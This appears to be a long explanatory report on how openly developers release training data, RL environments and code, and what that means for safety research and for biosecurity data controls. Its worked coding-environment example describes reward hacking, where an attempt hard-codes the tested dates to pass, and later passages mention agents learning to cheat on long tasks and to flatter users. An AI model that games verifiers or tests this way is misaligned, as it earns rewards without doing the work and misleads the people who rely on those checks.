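# Published training data and reinforcement-learning environments: what open release means for AI safety

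## What developers publish: documents, training data and reinforcement-learning environments

A large language model is a program that uses billions of numbers, called weights, to produce text and, increasingly, to carry out whole tasks with software tools. To set the weights, a developer runs text, worked examples and exercises through the program, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the output a little closer to the target. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model. These are called open-weight models. A much smaller group of developers also publishes the training text, the examples, and the reinforcement-learning environments (RL environments), which are practice tasks with a rule for scoring the result.

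Safety researchers care about this material because a model's faults often start there, and outsiders can trace a fault to its source only if that source is public. But the material can also help someone build a more capable model, or a harmful one, so people disagree about how much developers should release. Some want them to publish everything, some would withhold the parts that are dangerous or that speed up the field, and some doubt that publication alone gives much reason for trust.

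"Open" has several meanings in this area. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, calls its MiMo-V2.5-Pro model "fully open-sourced", but its list of what that covers includes only the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and a model card (a document describing the model), not the training data. A *fully open* model, in the stricter sense common among researchers, comes with its weights, its data, and the code and settings used to train it. *Open data* means that all or most of the data from every training stage is public, or identified precisely enough for someone else to rebuild it. *Documentation* is whatever the developer writes about the model, including technical reports, model cards, the longer safety documents called system cards, and descriptions of datasets.

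### The stages of training, and what each leaves behind

Olmo 3 is a good example because its developer released something at every stage. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, built it with several universities, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call the whole sequence from raw text to finished model the "model flow".

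Pretraining comes first and takes most of the training time. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic PDFs and other sources. Developers can publish this text and the software that prepared it. The software matters nearly as much as the text, because a web crawl contains many copies of the same page and a lot of junk, and the developer's filters determine what remains. Ai2 released the corpus along with its tools for removing duplicates and mixing sources.

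The next stage is midtraining, a shorter run on selected material. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction examples and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The "base" model, the one that exists before post-training, had therefore already seen material that looks like a chat assistant at work, although people often treat base models as blank predictors of web text. This matters to anyone studying where a behaviour comes from, and without the midtraining data an outsider would have to guess what the base model had seen. A final stage on long documents (50 billion tokens for the small model, 100 billion for the large one) extends how much text the model can handle at once.

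Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, each a prompt with a good response. Other models now write many of these responses. The Olmo 3 dataset for reasoning, for example, includes synthetic examples with long chains of thought. A useful release would therefore include the name of the model that wrote the responses, since a model trained on them may also pick up that model's habits.

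Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the model towards the preferred one. The pairs record the developer's judgments about what makes a good response. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without visible reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the length of responses in the pairs to encourage concise answers. Readers can see from the dataset that this brevity was deliberate, which they could not tell from the weights alone.

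In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without a sample response to copy. A *verifier* determines whether the attempt earns a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can publish the tasks, the setting the model acts in, and the verifier.

Some artefacts come from every stage of training. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training, and a researcher can use a series of them to find roughly when a behaviour appeared. Training logs record how the run went. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the models come with checkpoints and training logs as well as the training data, code and technical report.

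Checkpoints also make experiments cheaper. In Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger and colleagues put the main 32B reasoning model at about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Few outsiders will repeat that, but the paper also describes a smaller experiment. After the launch in November 2025, the team resumed its RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, with extra passes over the same dataset, which comes to roughly $226,000 at the same hourly price. A well-funded university group could attempt something similar from the published checkpoint, data and code. With weights alone, it could continue training only from the endpoint and on different tasks.

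### Describing data, pointing to it, releasing it

A developer can be "transparent about data" in ways that leave outsiders with very different powers.

The easiest way for a developer to disclose training data is to describe it. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, gives the pretraining total as 27 trillion tokens. A figure like that helps readers estimate the computing power used to train a model, but it doesn't help them find out whether the data included a particular forum, benchmark or virology paper. A description can also include shares by language and source, cut-off dates and filtering rules, but readers still have to take the developer's word for them.

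Pointing means publishing a list of web addresses or the name of an archived crawl. This lets a developer avoid copying text that belongs to other people, and outsiders can in principle fetch the same pages. But pages change and disappear, so someone who follows the list two years later gets a different dataset. They can't easily tell how different it is unless the developer also published a digital fingerprint of each document. A pointer to a fixed archive, such as a dated snapshot from Common Crawl, the non-profit that stores copies of the web, is more reliable, but outsiders still have to redo the filtering.

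Releasing training data means making the text itself available to download. A developer can release a *data pool*, which is everything the team collected and cleaned for a training stage, or a *data mix*, which is what the model actually trained on. Ai2 published both for Olmo 3. The pretraining pool holds 9 trillion tokens, and the mix, Dolma 3 Mix, holds about 6 trillion. The midtraining pool holds 2 trillion tokens and the mix 100 billion, so 95% of the candidate material may never have reached the model. A mix can also repeat or oversample parts of a pool.

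If an auditor finds a harmful document in the pool, the model might have seen it. Finding it in the mix is much better evidence that the model did, and the number of repetitions shows how often. Anyone who wants to test a different selection needs the pool, because it includes material that Ai2 left out of the mix. The pool doesn't include pages that the filters threw away, and recovering those takes the raw crawl and the filtering code. Ai2 also offers sample mixes of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

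The distinction also helps explain why sources give different sizes for Dolma 3. Ai2 (2025) calls it a 5.9-trillion-token dataset, "released in full", while the paper describes a 6-trillion-token mix and a 9-trillion-token pool. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to a version labelled 5.5 trillion, which matches the length of the 32B training run. These figures are compatible, but anyone who wants to check what the 32B model trained on has to download the right version.

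### A coding environment taken apart

RL environments are less familiar than text corpora, and a developer who says "we released the environment" may have left out as much as one who says "we released the data". A coding task is the easiest example to break down into its components.

Suppose a calendar library returns the wrong weekday for dates before 1970. The *task text* is a plain-English bug report with an instruction to fix the problem. The *container* is a packaged copy of a computer system that holds the library's code from just before the bug was fixed, the right version of the programming language, and the other software the library depends on. The model works inside the container, where it searches, opens and edits files, runs commands and reads the output. The *tests* are small programs that check the outcome. Suppose there are twelve. Three fail until the bug is fixed, and the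 other nine pass from the start and should keep passing, to guard against repairs that break something else. The *reward* rule turns the test results into a number, here 1 if all twelve pass at the end and 0 otherwise. The tests and reward rule together make up the verifier.

An environment also includes a harness, the software that gives the model a list of its tools and returns their results. People tend to forget the harness when they list an environment's contents. According to Leiphone's *深度拆解 MiMo-V2.6*, a Chinese analysis of a newer Xiaomi model, the company mixed several harnesses in one training run so that the model would not rely on the quirks of a single interface. A group that trains on the same tasks with one harness may get a model that does worse when the tools change.

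One pass through the task, from the first file opened to the final test, is called a *trajectory* or *rollout*. Xiaomi's trajectories average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Better than DeepSeek'*.

### From tests to learning: a worked example

How does a 0 or a 1 at the end of all this change the model? A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. NVIDIA uses it for its Nemotron 3 models and Xiaomi uses a variant. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. The quantity that counts is the *advantage*:

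advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts at the calendar bug pass, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, and the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Each passing attempt is 0.75 above the mean and each failing attempt is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. A passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a failing one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

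Training then makes the steps of the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and the steps of the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.58. Every step in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including steps that did nothing to fix the bug.

The size of the advantage depends on how hard the task currently is for the model. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each of them gets only +0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Some later versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the earlier example. Because a one-line setting can change the advantages in this way, it is useful to have the training code as well as the tasks.

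If a developer publishes the bug report and the container but keeps the tests that serve as the verifier, an outsider can run the model on the task and get eight attempts, but has no rewards for them. The outsider can write new tests, but small differences from the original tests change the training signal even when the model, the task and the eight attempts are identical. If the new tests are slightly more lenient and a third attempt passes, the mean reward rises to 0.375, passing attempts get +1.29 and failures get −0.77. The third attempt is then encouraged at +1.29, whereas the original training would have discouraged it at −0.58, and the weights of the other seven attempts change too. If the new tests are slightly stricter and only one attempt passes, the attempt that lost its pass drops from +1.73 to −0.38.

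Without the original tests, an outsider cannot reproduce the updates, and over many thousands of tasks cannot expect to end up with the same model. The outsider cannot reproduce the developer's reported pass rates either, because the tests define what counts as a pass. It is also impossible to see from outside whether the tests were any good. An attempt might have earned its reward by hard-coding the few dates that the tests check, which is *reward hacking*, or getting the reward without doing the task. Public verifiers have many flaws of this sort, and outsiders cannot look for them in a private verifier.

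Xiaomi's recent work shows that even the tests may not be enough. Leiphone gives the hypothetical example of a task with sixteen attempts, of which five pass. One finds the cause quickly and changes only what it must, another takes a less direct route, and another passes but makes unnecessary edits. By the formula above, all five get the same +1.48. Xiaomi wanted to tell them apart, so it added a grader that compares the attempts. In Groupwise Reward Synthesis, the grader draws up criteria from the differences it finds among the attempts, then combines a quality score with the test result. In Groupwise Advantage Redistribution, it shifts credit among the passing attempts towards the better ones.

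The reward for an attempt now depends on a grading model, that model's instructions, and the other attempts in the group, which change as training goes on. Someone with all the task texts, containers and tests would still be missing part of what determines the reward. The missing part is also expensive to rebuild. Franzen reports that grading took 12.7% of the RL budget for the larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.62 million.

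### What is in some actual releases

Olmo 3 is among the most complete releases. Its post-training datasets, called Dolci, are separate for each model variant and each training step. The reinforcement-learning data covers maths, code, instruction following and general chat, and the scoring code is public with the rest of the training code. Most of these tasks are much simpler than the calendar bug, with a prompt, one response and an answer that a program can check. General chat has no such answer, so it needs a less exact verifier, such as a judging model.

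One set in the Dolci collection was made to address a problem with partial openness. Researchers who test new RL methods usually start from open-weight models whose earlier training data is secret, and Ettinger and colleagues point to evidence that this has misled them. If test questions leaked into midtraining (*contamination*), training on random or wrong rewards can raise the score as much as training on correct ones, apparently because RL brings out answers the model already held. To rule this out, they released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which applies RL directly to the base model, using tasks checked for overlap with the pretraining and midtraining data. Researchers can't do that check for a model whose training data is secret, however good the published environments are.

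In the white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promises to release the weights, training software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights" for a family of three models. It puts the data at more than 10 trillion tokens and, in the closing section, calls it "most of the training data". The amount withheld is hard to work out. The paper mentions pretraining runs of up to 25 trillion tokens, but a run can use the same text more than once, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the size of the missing data. When the paper came out in December 2025, only the smallest model, Nano, was available.

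NVIDIA releases more of its reinforcement-learning material than most developers. NeMo Gym, its collection of environments, and the software that runs the training are both free to use and modify under the Apache 2.0 licence. The environments behind Nemotron 3 cover maths and science, competitive coding, software engineering, search, chat, tool use and long documents. NVIDIA trained on all of them at once and found this more stable and less prone to reward hacking than its earlier practice of training on one subject after another. That claim is worth checking elsewhere, and other developers and researchers can start with the public environments.

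The American company Prime Intellect published the RL software, post-training recipe and environments for INTELLECT-3. The environments are on a public hub where other people add their own. But Prime Intellect did not pretrain the model. It started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, whose pretraining corpus is not public. Outsiders can study in detail what Prime Intellect's training added, but they can't look up what the base model was trained on, so the contamination problem from the previous paragraphs fully applies.

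Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, released in September 2026, is far stronger than Olmo 3. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that the larger version, Pro, scores 46 on a widely used index of model ability. That is ahead of other open-weight models, while the best closed models score 53. The release consists of two main models, a small 9-billion-parameter model, and what TechNode calls "research resources for reinforcement learning". Franzen describes RL environments and training infrastructure as parts of an open "agent stack" that Xiaomi is assembling. On the day of release, however, Xiaomi's collection page, *MiMo-V2.6*, listed the three models but no environments.

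The public technical report is unusually specific about the scale of RL. Each step began with 1,568 prompts and sixteen attempts at each, or 25,088 trajectories, and thirty steps took under six days. For Pro, the cost works out at about $3.50 per trajectory. Repeating the full training would take more than the environments, because after RL Xiaomi added a stage in which the model continued from the middle of trajectories produced by "teacher" models, and no teacher appears on the release-day list.

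Most open-weight models come with less than this. Xiaomi's earlier MiMo-V2-Flash is a typical example. The European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry lists the weights as available under the permissive MIT licence, but notes that both pretraining and post-training data are "only specified on a high level". The base model can also be downloaded. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a popular model from Alibaba, has no downloadable base model, so researchers cannot compare the model before and after post-training.

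| Release | Weights | Pretraining data | Post-training examples and preferences | RL tasks and verifiers | Code and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Pools and mixes | Yes (Dolci) | Yes (Dolci, with scoring code) | Code, logs, intermediate checkpoints |
| Nemotron 3 | Yes; two larger models promised for later | What NVIDIA may redistribute | What NVIDIA may redistribute | NeMo Gym | Training software and recipes |
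| INTELLECT-3 | Yes | No (another company's base model) | Recipe | Yes, on a public hub | RL software |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Yes | Not in the release | Not in the release | "Research resources" | Technical report; final models on release day |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, as a typical open-weight model | Yes | Described only | Described only | Described only | Base and final model |

### What closed developers disclose, and how people grade openness

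Developers that keep their weights private publish increasingly long documents with test results, safety evaluations and accounts of misbehaviour, but these contain little about training data. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out how the company had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, names the kinds of source but gives readers no way to check individual documents. The sources were public web pages, private data from third parties, work by contractors and labelling services, conversations of users who had agreed, and text that Anthropic generated itself.

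Some developers have published even documents late or not at all. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that Google delayed the model card and report for Gemini 2.5 long enough to draw questions from British lawmakers. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so a person could download it yet know less about how Meta made it than about some closed models.

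Several groups have tried to grade all this, and they measure different things.

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must release the weights and the complete code under open terms. The rule for data is looser and requires only "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where to get any data that is public or for sale. Data that the developer cannot legally share may stay private as long as the description covers it. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, called this lax, arguing that nobody can study or rebuild a system from a description of its data and that the definition of open-source software had never allowed a developer to withhold part of the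 source. The Initiative answered that a strict rule would exclude models trained on data that no one should publish, such as medical records. Both points seem right, but they concern different goals. The critics' standard is the relevant one for safety, where the data is used to trace a fault to its source. A model whose developer describes its data only "on a high level" would probably fail even the looser standard.

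The European Open Source AI Index, which researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintain, rates each part of a release separately rather than giving a single verdict. The parts include base-model data, data for the finished model, and weights. The MiMo model, for example, gets credit for its weights but is marked down for its data, a difference that the phrase "open source" would obscure.

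The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team centred on Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the team added indicators on data acquisition and other subjects and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Poor scores on data predate those changes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, reports them in 2023 and 2024, and again in 2025 in both new data categories, which cover how companies acquire their data and what it contains.

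A company can score high here by answering questions, without releasing files. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Anthropic came second in 2025, though it publishes neither the weights nor the training data of its Claude models. Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, fell from first place in 2023 to near the bottom of the six.

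## The case for publishing everything

Most advocates of publishing everything build fully open models themselves. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, is the most prominent. EleutherAI, a non-profit with 15 staff, released its Pythia models with their checkpoints and the order of their training data. Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, lead the Apertus project with the national supercomputing centre. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training for Olmo before he left Ai2 in June 2026, argues for openness in his newsletter, Interconnects.

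Supporters of full release agree that outsiders shouldn't have to take a developer's word for how a model was made. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, and that understanding of AI "shouldn't be locked up in a few hands". Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, made a similar case to a US Senate forum in about October 2023, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. Biderman wrote that open data lets authors find out whether a model was trained on their work, and lets researchers tell whether a model worked out an answer or the answer was in its training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes two aims in its title, "democratizing" language models and making them "compliant". Compliance depends largely on whose text the developer used, so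 outsiders can't check it without seeing the data or being able to rebuild it.

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A model's behaviour comes from its training data and from what its training rewarded.
2. The weights don't show which data or rewards caused a behaviour.
3. Outsiders can't repeat a finding that depends on secret training material.
4. People who look for faults shouldn't need the developer's permission.
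5. Knowledge of how to make these models shouldn't sit with a few companies.

So developers should publish the data, environments, code and checkpoints along with the weights.

NVIDIA's openness is "actually a business decision", one of the vice-presidents in charge of Nemotron told Lambert in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. The company trains Nemotron partly to learn what its next chips will have to do, because customers keep those details to themselves, and partly because more people building AI means more buyers for its chips. Since the model doesn't have to earn money, NVIDIA can afford to give away datasets and the results of expensive experiments on how to blend them. Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests a less flattering motive, which is that NVIDIA benefits when model-building is spread across many firms,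 none of them strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that academics have an interest too, because their research depends on open models. NVIDIA also helps fund Ai2. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), NVIDIA and the US National Science Foundation together awarded it $152 million to build open AI for science.

NVIDIA and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter against early restrictions on open models. They defend open weights and ask the government to invest in shared datasets, but they don't ask companies to publish their own training data.

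### What data can explain that weights can't

The best evidence that data causes behaviour comes from experiments that change the data and nothing else. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes one by Minjoon Seo of KAIST, a South Korean university, and colleagues. They took checkpoints of an Olmo model from early, middle and late pretraining and restarted training from each. About every 100 steps they added new information to the batch and kept the rest of it the same. The model's confidence in a new fact jumped at once, faded as training continued on other text, and jumped again when the fact reappeared. Exact repeats made the model memorise quickly but also forget faster, while paraphrases slowed the forgetting. The model was more likely to retain facts that appeared more often, so it is worth counting the copies of a document in a training mix. The team needed the checkpoints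 to restart training and the original dataset to continue it.

A habit such as flattering the user is harder to trace than a single fact. It may come from thousands of examples and from rewards later in training, and it also depends on the model's architecture and the instructions the model gets in use. If the data is public, researchers can look for the cause but may not find it.

James Landay, of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says of weights released without data: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he argues that people who download such a model can't see what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does. He is clearly right about the training data, but only partly right about the behaviour. A researcher with the weights can switch off part of the network and see whether a behaviour disappears,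 which shows what produces the behaviour now but not why training put it there. The first kind of explanation may be enough to suppress a fault in an existing model, but keeping the fault out of the next model usually takes the second.

Some questions about training can also be answered without the data. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares language models with human brain activity as the models learn. It mainly studies the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the best model under 10 billion parameters that the researchers knew of with enough public checkpoints. They used ten, from one billion tokens into training to about four trillion. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows Olmo 3 through 42 checkpoints, along with three other model families. A developer could support much of this work by publishing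 checkpoints and keeping the text private. The reasons for publishing therefore differ for each part of a release, and the reason for publishing data is strongest where someone wants to trace a behaviour to its source or change the data and train again.

### Repeating results without asking

Biderman complains that the same model gets different scores on the same benchmark in different papers, and that nobody can explain the differences unless the evaluation code, training data and experimental setup are public. This seems right, and it is a modest demand compared with repeating a whole training run. Cameron Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that the published code and recipes are enough to reproduce every Olmo 3 checkpoint exactly, but most outsiders can afford to repeat only part of the run.

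Outsiders can sometimes test a finding from closed training by trying the same method on public models and environments, as the UK AI Security Institute did with a result on reward hacking. If the effect appears again, it is probably general, but if it doesn't, nobody outside the company can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the public materials were too different.

On permission, Biderman charges that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits, and that the only other scrutiny comes from audits the companies approve. The statement gives no count of suspensions, but it describes several academics who worked with Google on Baldur, a model for formal reasoning, and lost the use of it when the project ended. A company may also have to withdraw access against its will. Stanford HAI reports that a US export-control order forced Anthropic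 to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, completely offline. A researcher halfway through a study of either would have had to stop, even if Anthropic supported the work.

Files on a researcher's own disk mostly avoid this problem, though the licence matters. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open Language Models* that the terms for the first three generations of Google's Gemma let Google restrict use remotely, even though the weights were public.

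The claim about concentrated knowledge is more political. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert writes that academic scientists used to work at the forefront of new technologies and explain them to the public, and that the companies selling AI now do both. "Knowledge will always diffuse, but to whom?" he asks. Evidence can't settle how widely a society should spread this knowledge, and someone who worries about misuse could accept every fact Lambert cites and still want fewer people to have it. Publishing knowledge also doesn't give people the means to use it. Artzi observes that open-source software runs on donated labour, but that training a model also takes hardware and electricity that somebody has to pay for.

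### Researcher access or publication to everyone?

Most of the argument for publishing everything also supports a much less drastic policy called *managed access*. A developer would keep its data private but let approved researchers work with it on a secure server, with enough chips to resume training from checkpoints. Researchers could trace behaviours to their sources and repeat one another's experiments, and nobody else would get a ready-made training set. Statistical offices already do something similar with confidential records. Advocates of full release have to explain why managed access isn't enough.

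Biderman would answer that whoever grants access chooses the critics. A company has an obvious reason to prefer polite critics, and researchers who want to be invited back have a reason to be polite. This is an objection to developers deciding who gets access, but a public body could decide instead, under published rules and with a right of appeal. Biderman's examples don't count against such a scheme because they concern accounts and models that companies controlled, and Baldur involved losing access to a model, not to training data.

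Small groups are a harder problem for managed access. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a collection of independent researchers. It later released three models, each the largest open-source language model in the world at the time, and hundreds of researchers used them. An approval committee in 2020 might well have turned its founders away. Lambert describes visiting a leading university where many graduate students said they were building on Olmo, and writes that Ai2 could never have answered all the interesting questions itself. Many such projects must begin as a hunch that someone tests in an afternoon. If testing it requires an application and a three-month wait, a lot of people won't bother, and nobody will know what they would have found. A good scheme could have a fast track for students, but its reviewers would still have to judge in advance who might have something useful to say.

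Advocates also say that anyone should be able to repeat a result, which is more than science usually requires. Medical researchers publish studies of private patient records, and other qualified people can apply to check them. But people with no stake in the answer should be able to check a result, even after the original team loses interest. Managed access could allow this if the server stayed open for years and had enough computing power, but for a corpus of several trillion tokens, that would be a large continuing expense. Public files are much cheaper because other people store and copy them.

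For ordinary web text, maths problems or the preference pairs that taught Olmo 3 to be brief, the reply is convincing, because restricting access would take money and time and protect very little. The reply is much weaker for material that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, where a slower, narrower group of critics may be an acceptable trade-off. Publication also can't be undone. The signatories of NVIDIA's letter admit that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and the same is true of data. A developer who starts with managed access can still publish later.

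The argument supports publishing by default and requiring developers to justify each exception. It doesn't support publishing everything, and some advocates already ask for less. The standard that Stanford HAI endorses accepts a "thoroughly documented, auditable account" of the training data in place of the data itself. Someone must then audit that account, which again raises the question of who gives permission.

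### Do lessons from open models carry over?

Advocates of publishing everything accept that fully open models are weaker than the leading ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) acknowledges a gap between open models and the best performers. Lambert calls Ai2's work "far from the frontier", even against models of the same size. Wolfe suggests that openness itself may be part of the reason, because Ai2 had to drop some data sources to keep a licence that allows commercial use, and developers who hide their data don't face that restriction. If so, more money alone won't close the gap.

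Developers routinely use small models to predict how training data will affect larger ones. To choose the mix of text for Olmo 3, Ai2 trained many trial models of 30 million parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the final 32B model, and used their results to predict which mix would work best. According to Wolfe's account, models that small score no better than chance on many maths and code tests, so the team measured how much probability they assigned to the correct answer instead. This works when an ability grows gradually and leaves some trace early on. But if a dangerous behaviour only appears in stronger models, researchers who study the data behind a weaker one may draw the wrong conclusion or none at all. For example, a small model wouldn't reveal a habit of cheating on long software tasks if it couldn't attempt them.

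One response is to measure how a behaviour changes with model size. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced Olmicro, five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share one design and training recipe, with checkpoints from throughout training. A fault that grows steadily across all five is a reasonable warning about larger models. However, the largest is only about ten times the size of the smallest, so a prediction for a model hundreds of times larger would be a long extrapolation.

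Another response is to publish the data behind a large model. NVIDIA has now released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the largest Olmo 3. *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the vast majority of its data is open. Size alone is therefore a much weaker objection than it was a year earlier. Outsiders can search this data and run the model, but few can afford to retrain it with something changed, which would show causes most directly.

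Lambert worries more about the gap in post-training. In June 2026 he wrote that fully open recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind as other developers adopted new methods, including ways of training models for long tasks with tools. This matters for safety because post-training is where a model learns to act on its own and where rewards can teach it to cheat. Findings about how models memorise text probably carry over fairly well, but those about how the strongest agents go wrong will be less reliable until someone publishes a comparable post-training recipe.

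Landay argues that universities should build and study leading systems themselves, not proxies. That would require funding, and much of the current funding for open models comes from NVIDIA. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had championed open models. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, thinks NVIDIA's funding will very likely end, even though the company's financial interest in open models hasn't changed.

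## The case for withholding some data, environments and methods

People who want developers to withhold some material give two reasons. The first is that a few datasets or environments could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and nobody can recall them after release. The second is that good data, environments and methods help every developer build stronger models sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to control them. Someone can accept one reason and reject the other, since they can apply to different material. Measurements of a dangerous virus, for example, would do little for a company that builds coding assistants, and someone planning an epidemic would have no use for an excellent set of maths problems.

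### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

An early public argument about hazard was over GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics answered with ideas from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released it to show that partial withholding was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether lessons about software flaws apply to AI.

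Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on who would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication gives little help to attackers who could have worked out the result themselves, or who lack the skill or equipment to use it. It gives the most help to those who can apply the result but couldn't have discovered it. Defenders benefit if a good fix exists and people can easily install it. This is often true of software, where a patch may take only weeks to write, remove the flaw completely and reach users through automatic updates. Viruses are harder to defend against. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine, so research that makes a virus easier to manufacture may help attackers without giving defenders anything they can use.

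Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. They count only effects on security, so a result that does badly on their test might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

Researchers sometimes defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would set this argument aside and ask what the researcher would want the whole field to do. Their approach seems right for a dataset that only a few laboratories can produce, because it will remain unavailable if they all withhold it. It is much less convincing for a crawl of the public web, which anyone with enough storage can repeat.

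### The Biosecurity Data Levels

The hazard argument is easiest to assess in biology, where its supporters have said which data they would restrict. They worry more about biological models, which are trained on DNA or protein sequences, than about chatbots. Some developers have chosen to leave virus data out of training, which makes their models much worse at tasks involving viruses. But Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out that if the data is still on the web, someone else can train the finished model on it.

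*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on dual-use pathogen data. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the idea to a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping with bioweapons.

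Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, explains why it focuses on data rather than models in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview from March 2026. Academics share biological models freely and build on one another's, so restricting the models looked unworkable. The most worrying data is *functional* data, which links a change in a virus's genes to what the virus then does, such as how easily it spreads. Producing this data takes money, expertise and a laboratory, so few places do it.

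The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn | Examples of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The vast majority of biological data | None; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) | Virus genomes, protein sequences and protein structures | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
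| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Sequences labelled with their function; measurements of which hosts a virus can infect | Accredited identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Labelled sequences; animal experiments; transmission rates for different variants | Approval for each use; work inside a secure environment |
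| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential worse than the natural virus | Data on variants that experiments have shown to spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity | Pre-screening; a secure environment with closer tracking, including facial recognition |

At BDL-1, a researcher would need little more than an account and a plausible identity. Flu researchers already accept similar conditions from GISAID, the main database for flu genomes, which asks for an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. From BDL-2 up, the data would carry watermarks, hidden marks that help officials trace a leak. From BDL-3 up, researchers would send their code to the data and receive only results that someone had checked. The host could also plant decoys, fake records that no honest project should need, and treat any attempt to open one as a warning.

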